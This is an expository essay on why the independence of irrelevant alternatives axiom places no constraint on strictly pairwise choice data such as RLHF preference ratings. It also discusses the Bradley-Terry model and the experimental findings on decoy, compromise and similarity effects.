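# Why independence of irrelevant alternatives is vacuous in strictly pairwise comparison tasks

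## Pairwise tasks, choice sets and the independence axiom

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) holds when the odds of a person choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce built his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior* around a probabilistic version of this condition, and the model that follows from it is now standard in economics, psychology and statistics. IIA has more recently become a topic in machine learning, where developers of AI systems collect human choices, usually between two responses at a time, and analyse them with a close relative of Luce's model. However, IIA relates choices from different sets of options to one another, so it places no constraint on the odds between two options when the only set containing both is the pair itself.

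### How pairwise ratings train a reward model

These choices mostly serve reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses human judgments to shape a language model's behaviour. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which gives each response to a prompt a single numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores, typically with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. RLHF drew most of the attention in early 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but Lambert now describes it as one part of post-training, which also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.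 RLHF remains the main tool for style and other qualities that are hard to specify as rules.

In a single trial of the rating task, a rater reads two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the prompt is "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5, OpenAI's older model, answers in a short sentence that he did not. GPT-4 gives the same answer and adds that people often call Oppenheimer the father of the atomic bomb.

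Each trial is recorded as a triplet: the prompt, the response the rater picked and the response the rater passed over. The triplet doesn't record how much better the picked response was, or why. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the usual reason for accepting such a limited record, which is that people find it far easier to express a preference than to assign a calibrated score. Training recovers scores from the picks indirectly, by adjusting the reward model until responses that raters picked tend to score above those they passed over. The finished reward model can then score responses that no rater has seen, which is necessary because the language model keeps producing new ones.

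### Choice sets and choice probabilities

A choice set, which economists often call a menu, is the set of options a rater may pick from on one trial. In the Oppenheimer trial, the choice set has two members, the short answer and the longer one. A response the rater read earlier is not a member unless the rater can pick it now. The prompt stays fixed within a choice set. A set has no order, so the notation below does not record which response appeared on the left of the screen.

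Raters do not all agree, and the same rater may answer differently on different days, so the theory uses probabilities. The choice probability p(x, A) is the probability of picking option x when the choice set is A. *Cycle conditions for "Luce rationality"* (Rodrigues-Neto, Ryan and Taylor, 2025) uses this notation and requires that the probabilities of the options in A add up to one and that any option outside A has probability zero. With two options, one probability therefore determines the other. If p(x, {x, y}) is 0.6, then p(y, {x, y}) is 0.4, and the odds of x over y are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

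Authors differ on where the randomness comes from. For Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues, the probabilities describe one individual whose choices vary. Xu and colleagues imagine drawing a person at random from a population, so p(x, A) can reflect disagreement between people who each have settled tastes. The second reading seems to fit AI rating better, because many people contribute to one dataset. The choice of reading also affects whether IIA is plausible, as an example below shows.

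In a strictly pairwise task, every choice set has exactly two options and the rater must pick one of them. There is no tie, skip or "neither" button, because that would be a third option. The total number of responses does not matter, so showing four responses to one prompt two at a time over six trials is still a strictly pairwise task.

The definition matches what psychologists call a pair-comparison experiment. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, contrasts it with a complete choice experiment, which determines the choice probabilities for every subset of two or more objects. With three objects, the complete experiment adds only one choice set to the three pairs, the set of all three objects. With ten objects, it needs 1,013 choice sets, of which only 45 are pairs, so a strictly pairwise task leaves nearly all of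 them unobserved.

### Luce's axiom as a condition on ratios

Take two options, x and y, and any two choice sets, A and B, that both contain them. IIA is the condition that

p(x, A) / p(y, A) = p(x, B) / p(y, B).

The ratio of the probabilities of choosing x and y must be the same in sets A and B, whatever else the sets contain. Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues write this condition as p(x, A) p(y, B) = p(x, B) p(y, A), which avoids dividing by zero when nobody picks one of the options.

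Luce's own formulation looks different at first. As Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, state it, the probability of choosing x from a large set is the product of two other probabilities: that of choosing x from a smaller set inside the large one, and that of choosing from the large set something that belongs to the smaller. Write this equation once for x and once for y, then divide the first by the second. The probability of landing in the smaller set appears in both equations and cancels, and what remains is the ratio condition for the two sets. (Kenneth Arrow's theory of social choice has a condition of the same name, but it concerns how a group's ranking depends on the rankings of its members, and it involves no probabilities.)

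Suppose that 60% of raters pick x from {x, y} and 40% pick y, so the odds of x over y are 1.5. A third response, z, is then added, and half the raters pick it. Under IIA, the other half must split in the same proportion as before, with 30% picking x and 20% picking y. If 40% pick x and 10% pick y instead, the odds rise from 1.5 to 4, which violates IIA. IIA allows z to take any share of the choices, as long as it reduces the shares of x and y proportionally.

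| Choice set | Share of x | Share of y | Share of z | Odds of x over y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x, y} | 60% | 40% | – | 1.5 |
| {x, y, z}, IIA holds | 30% | 20% | 50% | 1.5 |
| {x, y, z}, IIA fails | 40% | 10% | 50% | 4 |

Proportional loss is sometimes hard to believe. Xu and colleagues consider three messages, each a guess at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half the population loves dogs and half loves cats, so "dog" and "cat" get 1/2 each when they are the only options. Now add "feline", which means the same as "cat", and assume that cat lovers are indifferent between the two words. "Cat" and "feline" must then have equal shares. IIA requires "dog" and "cat" to stay equal as well, so each message gets 1/3. But dog lovers have no reason to switch, so the sensible prediction is 1/2 for "dog" and 1/4 for each of the other two, which doubles the odds of "dog" over "cat"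 from 1 to 2.

In this example, dog lovers never pick "cat" and cat lovers never pick "dog", whether or not "feline" is an option, so each group alone satisfies the multiplied-out form of the condition. The violation appears only when the two groups' choices are pooled. A dataset built from many raters can therefore violate IIA even if every rater satisfies it, provided the dataset includes choice sets of different sizes.

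### The Bradley-Terry model and its tie to Luce

To get from picks to scores, developers need a rule that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, seven years before Luce's book. Pukdee and colleagues call it the predominant approach to learning from pairwise preferences. The model gives each option x one score, r(x), and sets

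p(x, {x, y}) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

Equivalently, the logarithm of the odds of x over y equals r(x) − r(y). Equal scores give a probability of one half. If the longer Oppenheimer answer has a score of 1.5 and the short one a score of 0.5, the difference is 1, and the model's probability that a rater picks the longer answer is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same probability. Because only differences enter the formula, the picks determine the scores for a given prompt only up to a constant added to all of them.

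Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the observed picks most probable. Each pick adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the rater picked. With the scores above, picking the longer answer adds a penalty of 0.31, and picking the short one adds 1.31. Training lowers the total penalty over the dataset. If there were only these two responses and 73 of 100 raters had picked the longer one, the best-fitting difference in scores would be log(73/27), or 0.99.

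Luce's model covers choice sets of any size. Yellott restates Luce's basic result, which assumes that no choice probability is zero or one: a complete system of choice probabilities satisfies the axiom if and only if each option x has a positive number v(x) such that

p(x, A) = v(x) / (sum of v over all options in A).

Dividing p(x, A) by p(y, A) cancels the sum and leaves v(x)/v(y), which does not depend on A, so the ratio is the same in every choice set that contains x and y. Conversely, any system of probabilities that satisfies the axiom can be generated from such values v, which are unique up to a common multiplier.

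When A is the pair {x, y}, the sum has two terms and the formula becomes v(x)/(v(x) + v(y)). If r(x) is the logarithm of v(x), dividing the numerator and denominator by v(x) gives the Bradley-Terry formula. The Bradley-Terry model is thus Luce's model for choice sets of two. Authors in machine learning often combine the two names. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026), for example, refers to the "Bradley–Terry or Luce (BTL) model".

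Luce's formula can also turn scores fitted to pairs into choice probabilities for a larger set. If the Oppenheimer example gains a third response with a score of 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.58 for the longer answer and 0.21 for each of the others. The odds of the longer answer over the original short one remain 2.72. No rater compared the three responses side by side, so the constant odds come only from the formula.

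Writers connect preference learning with IIA in this sense. Xu and colleagues do so most directly, writing that existing RLHF algorithms can reward undesirable responses because the underlying models "assume independence of irrelevant alternatives". A Stanford textbook, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), makes IIA a central theme of its opening chapter, which connects the axiom with the Elo ratings used in chess and with direct preference optimization, a method that tunes a language model on pairs without training a separate reward model.

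The statement correctly describes the family of models, but the pairwise data to which developers usually fit them cannot violate IIA. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm remark in passing that Luce's axiom "is vacuous for binary choice", because the only two-member set containing both x and y is {x, y} itself and there is no second set to compare it with. Raters' choices can still contradict the Bradley-Terry model in other ways, for instance when the odds around a cycle of three responses do not multiply to one. Xu and colleagues grant that the flaw they attribute to IIA "is not pronounced" in the most common recipe, where the reward model learns from pairs.

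## Why the axiom places no limit on choices between two options

Alós-Ferrer and Mihm do not prove their remark about binary choice. The proof is short, but writing it out shows which features of the rating task it depends on.

1. IIA relates the probabilities of choosing two options, x and y, in two choice sets, A and B, that both contain x and y.
2. In a strictly pairwise task every choice set has exactly two options, so the only choice set that contains both x and y is {x, y}.
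3. In such a task, therefore, A and B are both {x, y}.
4. The condition p(x, A) p(y, B) = p(x, B) p(y, A) then has the same product, p(x, {x, y}) p(y, {x, y}), on each side, and it holds whatever the probabilities are.

If 60% of raters pick x over y, both sides of the equation equal 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If 99% pick x, both sides equal 0.0099. The two sides are also equal for every other pair, so raters could pick x over y, y over z and z over x, each 90% of the time, without violating IIA.

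Luce's own formulation, which uses a product of two probabilities, also places no limit on choices between two options. The smaller set must contain x, so it is either {x, y} itself or {x}. If it is {x, y}, the equation multiplies p(x, {x, y}) by one. If it is {x}, the equation multiplies one by p(x, {x, y}), since a person with a single option is certain to choose it. Either way, the equation only sets p(x, {x, y}) equal to itself.

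### The same proof as a round trip

Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues express IIA in terms of cycles. A cycle is a sequence of options that ends where it began, in which each option shares a choice set with the next. A two-cycle goes from x to y through a choice set A and returns to x through a choice set B. It is consistent if choosing x from A and y from B is exactly as probable as choosing y from A and x from B. IIA is the condition that all two-cycles are consistent.

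Suppose x and y are chosen 60% and 40% of the time as a pair, but 40% and 10% of the time when z is added. The probability of choosing x from the pair and y from the triple is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, while the probability of choosing y from the pair and x from the triple is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. IIA requires these two probabilities to be equal, so it fails here.

The options can be drawn as points, with one line joining x to y for every choice set that contains both. If raters see both the pair and the triple, two lines join x to y, so a cycle can go from x to y along one and return along the other. In a strictly pairwise task, only one line joins them, so a cycle from x to y and back must use the same line both ways, and the two products have identical factors. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm call a cycle that stays within one choice set degenerate, and degenerate cycles are always consistent.

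The longer cycle from x to y to z and back to x uses three different pairs, and its two directions can have different probabilities. The product rule requires these probabilities to be equal, but it is a separate condition from IIA as defined here.

Some authors use the name IIA for both conditions together, which can make the vacuity claim look false. In *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, Seshadri and Ugander (2020) count choices as satisfying IIA only if Luce's formula generates all the probabilities. On pairs, this condition is the Bradley-Terry model, which data can contradict, so testing it requires data, whereas testing an empty condition would require none. They prove that the number of choices needed for a test covering all possible choice sets grows at least exponentially with the number of options. For a test covering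 only pairs, their lower bound grows in proportion to the number of options. The two usages of IIA coincide when every choice set is available and every probability is positive, but they differ when raters see only pairs.

### What a third option changes

Luce informally described IIA as the idea that a comparison of two alternatives "should be unaffected by the addition of alternatives or the subtraction of old ones" (quoted in Lambrecht, 2020, *Independence of Alternatives in ranking models*). Adding an option to {x, y} produces a set of three, which a strictly pairwise task never offers, and removing one leaves nothing to compare.

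The second premise depends on the design of the task. It fits the usual practice in training reward models, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that developers often convert rankings of several responses into pairwise labels. A file of pairs can therefore come from raters who saw four responses, and the proof depends on the set the rater chose from.

IIA constrains choices only if two different choice sets have at least two options in common, so including one larger set isn't always enough to give the axiom content. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm consider an experiment with the choice sets {a, b, c}, {a, d}, {b, d} and {c, d}. One set has three options, but no two sets share more than one, so IIA still places no limit on choices. Adding {a, b} would change this, because a and b would then appear together both as a pair and beside c. IIA would also constrain choices in an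 experiment consisting of {a, b, c} and {a, b, d}, which has no pairs at all. A strictly pairwise task is thus one of several designs in which the axiom is empty, though probably the most common.

### The assumption that only the choice set matters

The notation p(x, A) itself assumes that, for a given prompt, the probability of choosing x depends only on the choice set A. Seshadri and Ugander make this explicit by treating each recorded choice as an independent draw from fixed probabilities. The assumption fails for a rater whose choices shift with earlier comparisons.

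Suppose a rater picks x over y 70% of the time after a trial with two poor responses, but only 50% of the time after a trial with two good ones. This does not violate IIA, although it appears to if A stands for the first situation and B for the second in the two-cycle equation. The left side is then 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the right side is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

The calculation is mistaken because A and B are the same set, {x, y}, and it has given the single quantity p(x, {x, y}) two different values. The assumption that this quantity has one value fails here. An analyst can restore it by averaging over histories. If each kind of trial comes first equally often, the rater picks x 60% of the time overall, and the equation is an identity again, although the 60% depends on the mix of trials. The analyst can instead add the history h to the notation and write p(x, A, h). IIA then compares choice sets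 at the same h, and for each h there is still only one set that contains both x and y.

If a rater's choice between x and y shifts after seeing an earlier response z, the shift does not violate IIA, because the rater cannot pick z and the choice set is still {x, y}. Treating the set as {x, y, z} because the rater still has z in mind would make the shift a violation, but it would also change what a choice set is. It would replace IIA with a different hypothesis, that earlier trials make no difference to the present choice. Pairwise data can refute that hypothesis, which seems a good reason to give it its own name. The same reasoning covers a rater who favours whichever response appears on the left, because the choice probability then depends on the layout as well as the set.

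### Regularity, property alpha and the weak axiom

Other well-known conditions on choice, such as regularity, become empty in the same way. Regularity says that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one, so p(x, A) ≥ p(x, B) whenever A lies inside B and contains x. Luce's model implies regularity because a new option only enlarges the sum in the denominator, but many models that break IIA satisfy it too. To test regularity, an experimenter needs one choice set inside another, and two different pairs are never nested, even when they share an option, as {x, y} and {x, z} do.

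Amartya Sen's property alpha applies to choices without randomness. It says that a person who chooses x from a set must also choose x from any subset that contains it. In an old joke, usually told of Sidney Morgenbesser, a customer orders apple pie when the alternative is blueberry. When the waiter mentions that there is also cherry, the customer switches to blueberry. This violates property alpha because the customer chooses blueberry from the three pies but not from the pair. If apple and blueberry were the only options, the customer's choice could not violate the property.

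The weak axiom of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, rules out choosing x from one set and y from another when both sets contain both options. It has the same structure as IIA, and again, two pairs that both contain x and y are the same set, so the axiom rules nothing out. The axiom applies only to a choice function, which assigns one fixed choice to each set, so it doesn't apply to a rater who picks x from {x, y} on Monday and y on Tuesday. An analyst must first decide whether to treat the change as random, which leads back to choice probabilities, or as an effect of history.

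### Arrow's condition of the same name

Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives applies to a different problem, combining many people's rankings into one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the alternatives and the people are fixed. A profile lists how each person ranks all the alternatives, and an aggregation procedure assigns a collective ranking to each profile. Arrow's condition says that if each person's preference between x and y is the same in two profiles, the collective ranking of x and y must also be the same in both, however much people's views of other alternatives differ. Luce's condition instead holds the chooser fixed and varies the options on offer.

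The Borda count, which awards points by position, violates Arrow's condition. With three candidates, a voter's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the third gets none. Suppose three voters rank the candidates x, y, z, and two voters rank them y, z, x. Then y beats x by seven points to six. If the two voters move z to the bottom and rank the candidates y, x, z, then x beats y by eight points to seven, even though no voter has changed their ranking of x relative to y.

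With only two candidates, x and y, each voter's ranking is a single preference between them, so two profiles that agree on x and y are the same profile. A procedure assigns one collective ranking to each profile, so every procedure satisfies Arrow's condition, which here only requires that ranking to equal itself. This is why his theorem, which shows that no procedure meets a short list of reasonable conditions, needs at least three candidates, since majority voting meets all the conditions when there are two.

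Luce's condition is vacuous when each choice set has two members, however many responses there are in total, whereas Arrow's is vacuous only when there are just two responses to rank. If raters compare ten responses two at a time, their choices cannot violate Luce's condition, but a method that combines those choices into one ranking of the ten can still violate Arrow's.

### A rater who fits every pair and breaks IIA with three

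An example from Lambrecht shows how little one can learn about Luce's condition from pairwise data. In it, a government ranks policies by drawing coloured balls from an urn, with one colour for each policy. In the relevant version, the first colour drawn takes last place, the next new colour takes second-to-last place, and so on.

The urn can also describe a rater who works by elimination. Suppose response x has two faults, y has four and z has one. The rater notices faults one at a time, with every remaining fault equally likely to be next, and eliminates a response as soon as they notice one of its faults. The rater picks the last response left.

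When choosing between x and y, the rater picks x if the first fault they notice is one of y's four rather than one of x's two. The probability of this is 4/6, so the odds of x over y are 2. By the same reasoning, the odds of z over x are 2 and the odds of z over y are 4. The Bradley-Terry model fits these odds exactly when v is proportional to 4 for z, 2 for x and 1 for y, so no amount of pairwise data would count against the model.

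When all three options are offered, y wins only if the rater strikes out both x and z before noticing any fault in y. The rater could notice a fault in x first (probability 2/7) and then the one in z before any of y's (1/5), or notice z's fault first (1/7) and then one of x's before any of y's (2/6). y's total probability of winning is therefore about 0.105. The same method gives about 0.286 for x and 0.610 for z.

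| Choice set | Share of x | Share of y | Share of z | Odds of x over y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x, y} | 66.7% | 33.3% | – | 2 |
| {x, z} | 33.3% | – | 66.7% | – |
| {y, z} | – | 20.0% | 80.0% | – |
| {x, y, z}, as IIA predicts from the pairs | 28.6% | 14.3% | 57.1% | 2 |
| {x, y, z}, as the rater chooses | 28.6% | 10.5% | 61.0% | 2.73 |

The odds of x over y rise from 2 to 2.73, which violates IIA, even though z does not affect how x and y compare in the everyday sense. Their faults are the same in both sets, and the probability that x outlasts y is 2/3 in both. Lambrecht calls this unchanged probability "independence of alternatives" and argues that it captures Luce's informal idea better than the ratio condition does. The argument is persuasive, at least in this rater's case. A rater can violate IIA without being irrational or even distracted by the extra option.

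### Three meanings of "IIA holds"

The claim that IIA holds for pairwise ratings might mean that the data cannot violate it, that raters would obey it if they saw three options, or that assuming it is harmless. The proof shows only that the data cannot violate it.

Finding out whether raters would obey IIA with three options requires data from choice sets larger than pairs. Seshadri and Ugander note that if some choice sets receive no data, any test covering those sets does no better in the worst case than a random guess, because all the violations may be in the sets without data. Most experiments that reject IIA therefore use three options and compare choices from a pair with choices from the full triple. Even then, Seshadri and Ugander recount a rough calculation by Luce suggesting that estimating the two ratios precisely enough would take thousands of choices.

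*Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) reports online surveys about which items people find similar, and finds that violations of the axiom were common even when the questions were generated at random. The violations are therefore hard to attribute to options chosen to provoke them. Because the surveys asked about similarity rather than quality, the result doesn't settle whether raters of AI responses would obey the axiom, but it is a reason not to assume that they would.

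Pairwise data can also indirectly refute the claim that raters obey IIA, but can never confirm it. If raters obeyed IIA when choosing among x, y and z, their odds in each pair would equal the ratio of those two responses' shares in the triple, so the odds of x over y, y over z and z over x would multiply to one. Raters whose pairwise odds break this product rule must therefore violate IIA when all three responses are available, assuming each has some chance of being picked. Raters who satisfy the rule may still violate IIA, as the fault-finding rater does.

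An analyst who only describes choices between two options can safely assume IIA, because it adds nothing to the description. The assumption matters once the analyst predicts choices from a larger set. For the fault-finding rater, Luce's formula gives y a share of 14.3% when the true share is 10.5%, an error many users could tolerate. The error is larger for Xu and colleagues' pet lovers, where the formula gives "dog" a third of the choices instead of half. If people offered only "cat" and "feline" pick at random, every pair in that example splits evenly and equal scores fit perfectly. Collecting more pairwise choices would therefore make the analyst more certain of the equal scores without correcting the prediction.

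## Decoy, compromise and similarity effects need a third option

Psychologists and marketing researchers have found three ways that an added option consistently shifts the odds between two existing ones. In the decoy effect, the added option is inferior to one of the two, and that one gains share. In the compromise effect, an option gains share when the addition makes it the middle one. In the three-option similarity effect, the addition takes share mainly from the option it resembles, as "feline" took it from "cat". All three effects violate IIA, but none can be observed in strictly pairwise ratings, because each is a difference between choices from two sets, at least one of which must contain three options.

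### The effects in two attributes

Suppose x and y differ on two attributes, each scored from 0 to 10, with higher scores better. Option x scores 3 on the first attribute and 7 on the second, while y scores 6 and 4. For example, x and y might be two answers to the same question, scored on detail and brevity, with y the longer answer. Neither option is better on both attributes, so the choice depends on how much of one a person would give up for the other. The effect of a third option, z, on that choice depends on its scores on the two attributes.

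| Scores of z | Relation to x and y | Effect | Odds of y over x | Breaks regularity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | Worse than y on both attributes, better than x on the first | Decoy | Rise | Often |
| 9 and 1 | Makes y the middle option | Compromise | Rise | Sometimes |
| 6.5 and 3.5 | Close to y and about as good | Similarity | Fall | No |

The last column concerns regularity, the weaker condition that adding an option never raises the share of an existing one.

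To measure any of these effects, set aside the choices that went to z and work out y's share of the rest. Writing T for the set {x, y, z}, the effect of z on y is

E = p(y, T) / (p(x, T) + p(y, T)) − p(y, {x, y}).

*Choice in Context* (Simonson and Tversky, 1992) uses this measure to test for compromise effects, although its decoy experiments compare total shares. Under IIA the two terms of E are equal, so E is zero. A decoy or compromise effect that favours y makes E positive, and a similarity effect that disfavours y makes it negative.

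In a strictly pairwise task nobody chooses from T, so the first term has no value and E is undefined. An undefined E is not evidence for or against an effect of z. Measuring E as zero would be evidence that z makes no difference, but that requires choices from both the pair and the triple, with y taking the same fraction of the x-or-y choices in each.

Raters may tend to favour y when z is also on offer, even if no one tests for it. But this tendency concerns choices among three options, so it cannot have distorted the choices they made from pairs. Luce's formula cannot be used to estimate the tendency from pairwise data, because it assumes IIA and so predicts an E of exactly zero for every z, regardless of how raters would choose among all three.

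Some researchers define the effects differently, but their definitions still require a set of three options. *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute Balance Effects in Choice* (2004) describes compromise as y doing better in {x, y, z} than in either {x, y} or {y, z}. Trueblood, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, leave out the pairs and compare two triples, one in which the added option should favour x and one in which it should favour y.

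### Experiments with decoys

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film, each described by two attributes. One beer cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50. Another cost $2.60 and was rated 70. A decoy for the cheaper beer also cost $1.80 but was rated 40. Nobody had a reason to prefer the decoy to the other $1.80 beer, but it was still cheaper than the $2.60 beer.

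Only 2% of choices went to the decoys, but the option a decoy was meant to help (the target) had an average share 9.2 percentage points higher with the decoy than without it. The target's share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. These rises violate regularity as well as IIA. Luce had written in 1977 that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not yet contradicted, so the result was also evidence against many models built to replace his.

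The effect was smaller when the same people made both choices. Ninety-three of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, and the target's share was 53%, compared with 56% with them. Huber and colleagues suspect that many students repeated their earlier answers.

Decoys that were worse than the target on its weaker attribute, such as the beer rated 40, added about 13 points to the target's share, while those worse on its stronger attribute added about 4. One explanation is that a rating of 40 widens the range of quality on offer, which makes the gap between 50 and 70 look smaller. But more extreme decoys, such as a beer rated 30, had no larger effect, so range is probably not the whole explanation.

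Simonson and Tversky propose a different mechanism, which they call tradeoff contrast. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, illustrate it with three cars. Moving from a $25,000 car that does 25 miles per gallon to a $35,000 car that does 35 costs $1,000 for each extra mile per gallon. Moving on to a $42,000 car that does 36 costs $7,000 for one more. Compared with $7,000, the price of $1,000 looks like a bargain, which favours the $35,000 car. If only the two cheaper cars are on offer, there is a single exchange rate and the choice set has no other rate to compare it with. (A buyer may still remember rates from earlier choices, but that is carryover.)

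Pairwise choices involving a decoy can contradict the Bradley-Terry model without showing a decoy effect. Suppose people always pick the target over the decoy but split between the decoy and the competitor, and also between the target and the competitor. Huber and colleagues point out that no single scale of scores fits all three pairs, because the target would have to lie infinitely far above the decoy while both lie a finite distance from the competitor. We cannot tell from these choices what would happen to the target's share if all three options were available together.

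### The microwave-oven study

An experiment by Simonson and Tversky separates knowing about a third option from being offered it. All participants first examined pictures and descriptions of five microwave ovens from a shop catalogue. Half then chose between a small Emerson oven, on sale at about $71, and a medium-sized Panasonic, on sale at about $117. The other half could also choose a larger Panasonic at about $180. Both cheaper ovens were 35% off, and the large one was only 10% off. The medium-sized oven looked like a better deal than the large one but did not strictly dominate it, because the large one had more room inside.

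| Oven | Share of choices from two | Share of choices from three | Share from three if IIA held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson | 57% | 27% | 50% |
| Medium Panasonic | 43% | 60% | 37% |
| Large Panasonic | – | 13% | 13% |

Among people who picked one of the two cheaper ovens, the Panasonic's share rose from 43% to 69%, so E is 0.26. The odds of choosing the Panasonic over the Emerson rose from about 0.75 to 2.2. These figures are rough because each group had only 60 people. The evidence against IIA is stronger than the evidence against regularity. The shift in the log odds is about 2.7 times its standard error, while the rise in the Panasonic's total share, from 43% to 60%, had a test statistic of 1.9, which was significant at the 5% level only because the test was one-sided.

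The people who chose between two ovens had already seen the large Panasonic, so the difference between the groups can't be due to what people learned about the market from seeing it. Simonson and Tversky used these pairwise choices as the baseline for measuring the effect. By the same standard, if a rater's memory of a third response from an earlier trial influences a choice between two others, that influence is not a decoy effect. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of being able to pick the third oven from the effect of having it in view at the moment of choice, which matters for tasks that display an option without offering it.

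### Compromise

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted the compromise effect by arguing that people who are unsure what they want pick the option they can best justify. A middle option is easy to defend because it gives up little on either attribute. He tested the prediction by asking 372 students to choose among televisions, apartments, calculators, calculator batteries or mouthwashes. An option's share was 17.5 points larger on average when it was in the middle, and the difference was statistically significant in 9 of 11 cases.

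Most of these comparisons are between two sets of three options. The calculators, for example, varied in their number of functions, and those with more functions were more likely to need repair. When students chose among calculators with 8, 16 and 24 functions, 48% picked the one with 16 and 47% the one with 24. When they chose among 16, 24 and 32 functions, the shares were 26% and 45%. The odds of choosing the 16-function calculator over the 24-function one fell from 1.02 to 0.58, which violates IIA even though neither set is a pair.

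Simonson and Tversky asked one group of students to choose between two Minolta cameras, priced at $170 and $240, and the choices split evenly. A second group could also choose a $470 model, and 22% picked the $170 camera, 57% the $240 camera and 21% the $470 camera. The odds of choosing the $240 camera over the $170 one rose from 1 to 2.6. The $240 camera's share of all choices also rose, from 50% to 57%, but with groups of 106 and 115 people this increase could easily be chance. The study is therefore good evidence against IIA but hardly any evidence against regularity.

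A compromise effect can occur without violating regularity because the added option also takes some choices from the middle option, y. If it takes proportionally more from the far option, y gains relative to that option even though y's overall share falls. The outcome depends partly on how far the added option is from y. An added option very close to y competes with it directly, as in the similarity effect, so Simonson placed the added televisions and apartments well away from the existing ones.

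Simonson and Tversky explain the compromise effect by assuming that a disadvantage counts for more than an equally large advantage. An extreme option has one large disadvantage relative to the opposite extreme, whereas the middle option has only small ones. With only two options, neither is more extreme than the other, so this assumption cannot produce a compromise effect.

Sometimes people dislike only one extreme. Simonson and Tversky offered cassette players at $40 and $150, and 51% of people picked the cheaper one. When they also offered a $65 player, 9% picked the $40 player and 43% picked the $150 one. The odds of choosing the $150 player over the $40 one rose from about even to nearly five to one. Simonson and Tversky call this pattern polarization and say they have no definite explanation for why low quality put people off more than high prices did.

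The idea that people choose options they can justify has mixed support. Simonson told some students that the class would evaluate their choices and that they might have to defend them. The decoy effect, measured as the difference in an option's share between sets where it had a decoy and sets where its rival had one, was 17 points larger for these students than for students whose answers were confidential. The compromise effect was only 2.6 points larger, which was not statistically significant. Reasons may well explain part of the decoy effect, but this experiment gives little evidence that the need to persuade others drives the compromise effect.

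### Similarity and mixed tastes

Amos Tversky's 1972 work on similarity predates research on the other two effects. He proposed that people choose through elimination by aspects, in which they consider one desirable feature at a time and discard every option that lacks it. *Elimination by aspects*, an entry on BehavioralEconomics.com, gives the example of a traveller who first rules out hotels with fewer than three stars, then narrows the list by distance from the beach and by guest reviews. In Tversky's model, the order of the features is random, but important ones are more likely to come early.

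In elimination by aspects, similar options tend to survive or drop out together because they share most of their features. A single person who is equally likely to start by looking for a dog or for a cat would therefore produce the same shares as Xu and colleagues' divided population of pet lovers. These shares violate IIA, but neither "dog" nor "cat" gains share when "feline" is added. This form of the similarity effect therefore satisfies regularity, as elimination by aspects always does.

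Tversky tested for the similarity effect in individuals. According to Trueblood and colleagues, all eight participants showed it when choosing between gambles and six of eight did when choosing between scholarship candidates, but only three of eight did when judging visual patterns. In a later visual task, Trueblood and colleagues asked 62 students to pick the largest of three rectangles over 720 trials each, and 69% showed the effect.

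Results for individuals matter because, as with the pet lovers, pooling different tastes can produce a similarity effect that no individual shows. Pooling has a harder time explaining violations of regularity. Simonson and Tversky note that if each person picks the option they value most, regularity holds for the group however much tastes differ. Under further assumptions that they consider very plausible, a new extreme option would also draw such people away from the middle option more than from the far one, which is the reverse of the compromise effect. Mixed tastes might therefore explain some similarity effects, but they explain the microwave oven and camera results poorly.

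### The dispute over decoys

Three decades after the first experiments, Frederick, Lee and Baskin questioned whether the decoy effect occurs outside questionnaires that describe each option with two numbers. Their results across 38 studies depended heavily on how people learned about the options.

| How people learned about the options | Cases | Significant decoy effects |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 5 | 4 |
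| Numbers with a picture or a verbal description | 5 | 2 |
| At least one attribute to see, taste or otherwise experience | 27 | 0 |

In one study, 507 people chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516. Adding a 23% chance of $507 as a decoy raised the share who chose the riskier gamble from 14% to 28%. When people saw the chances on a shaded wheel instead of as numbers, the decoy made no significant difference (24% without it, 26% with it). Some decoys seemed to make the option they resembled less popular. When people tasted soft drinks, adding a watered-down grape drink lowered the share who chose ordinary grape from 53% to 39%, though the drop fell just short of statistical significance.

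Frederick and colleagues also failed to reproduce several published effects. Simonson and Tversky had offered people $6 or an elegant pen, and the share choosing the pen rose from 36% to 46% when an unattractive pen was also available. When Frederick and colleagues repeated the study with 518 people, the share fell slightly. They also found no reliable effect when they repeated Simonson and Tversky's study of paper towels and tissues. But that repeat was small, and about a quarter of the people offered the inferior tissues chose them, so those tissues were hardly a decoy. Frederick and colleagues did not repeat the microwave-oven study.

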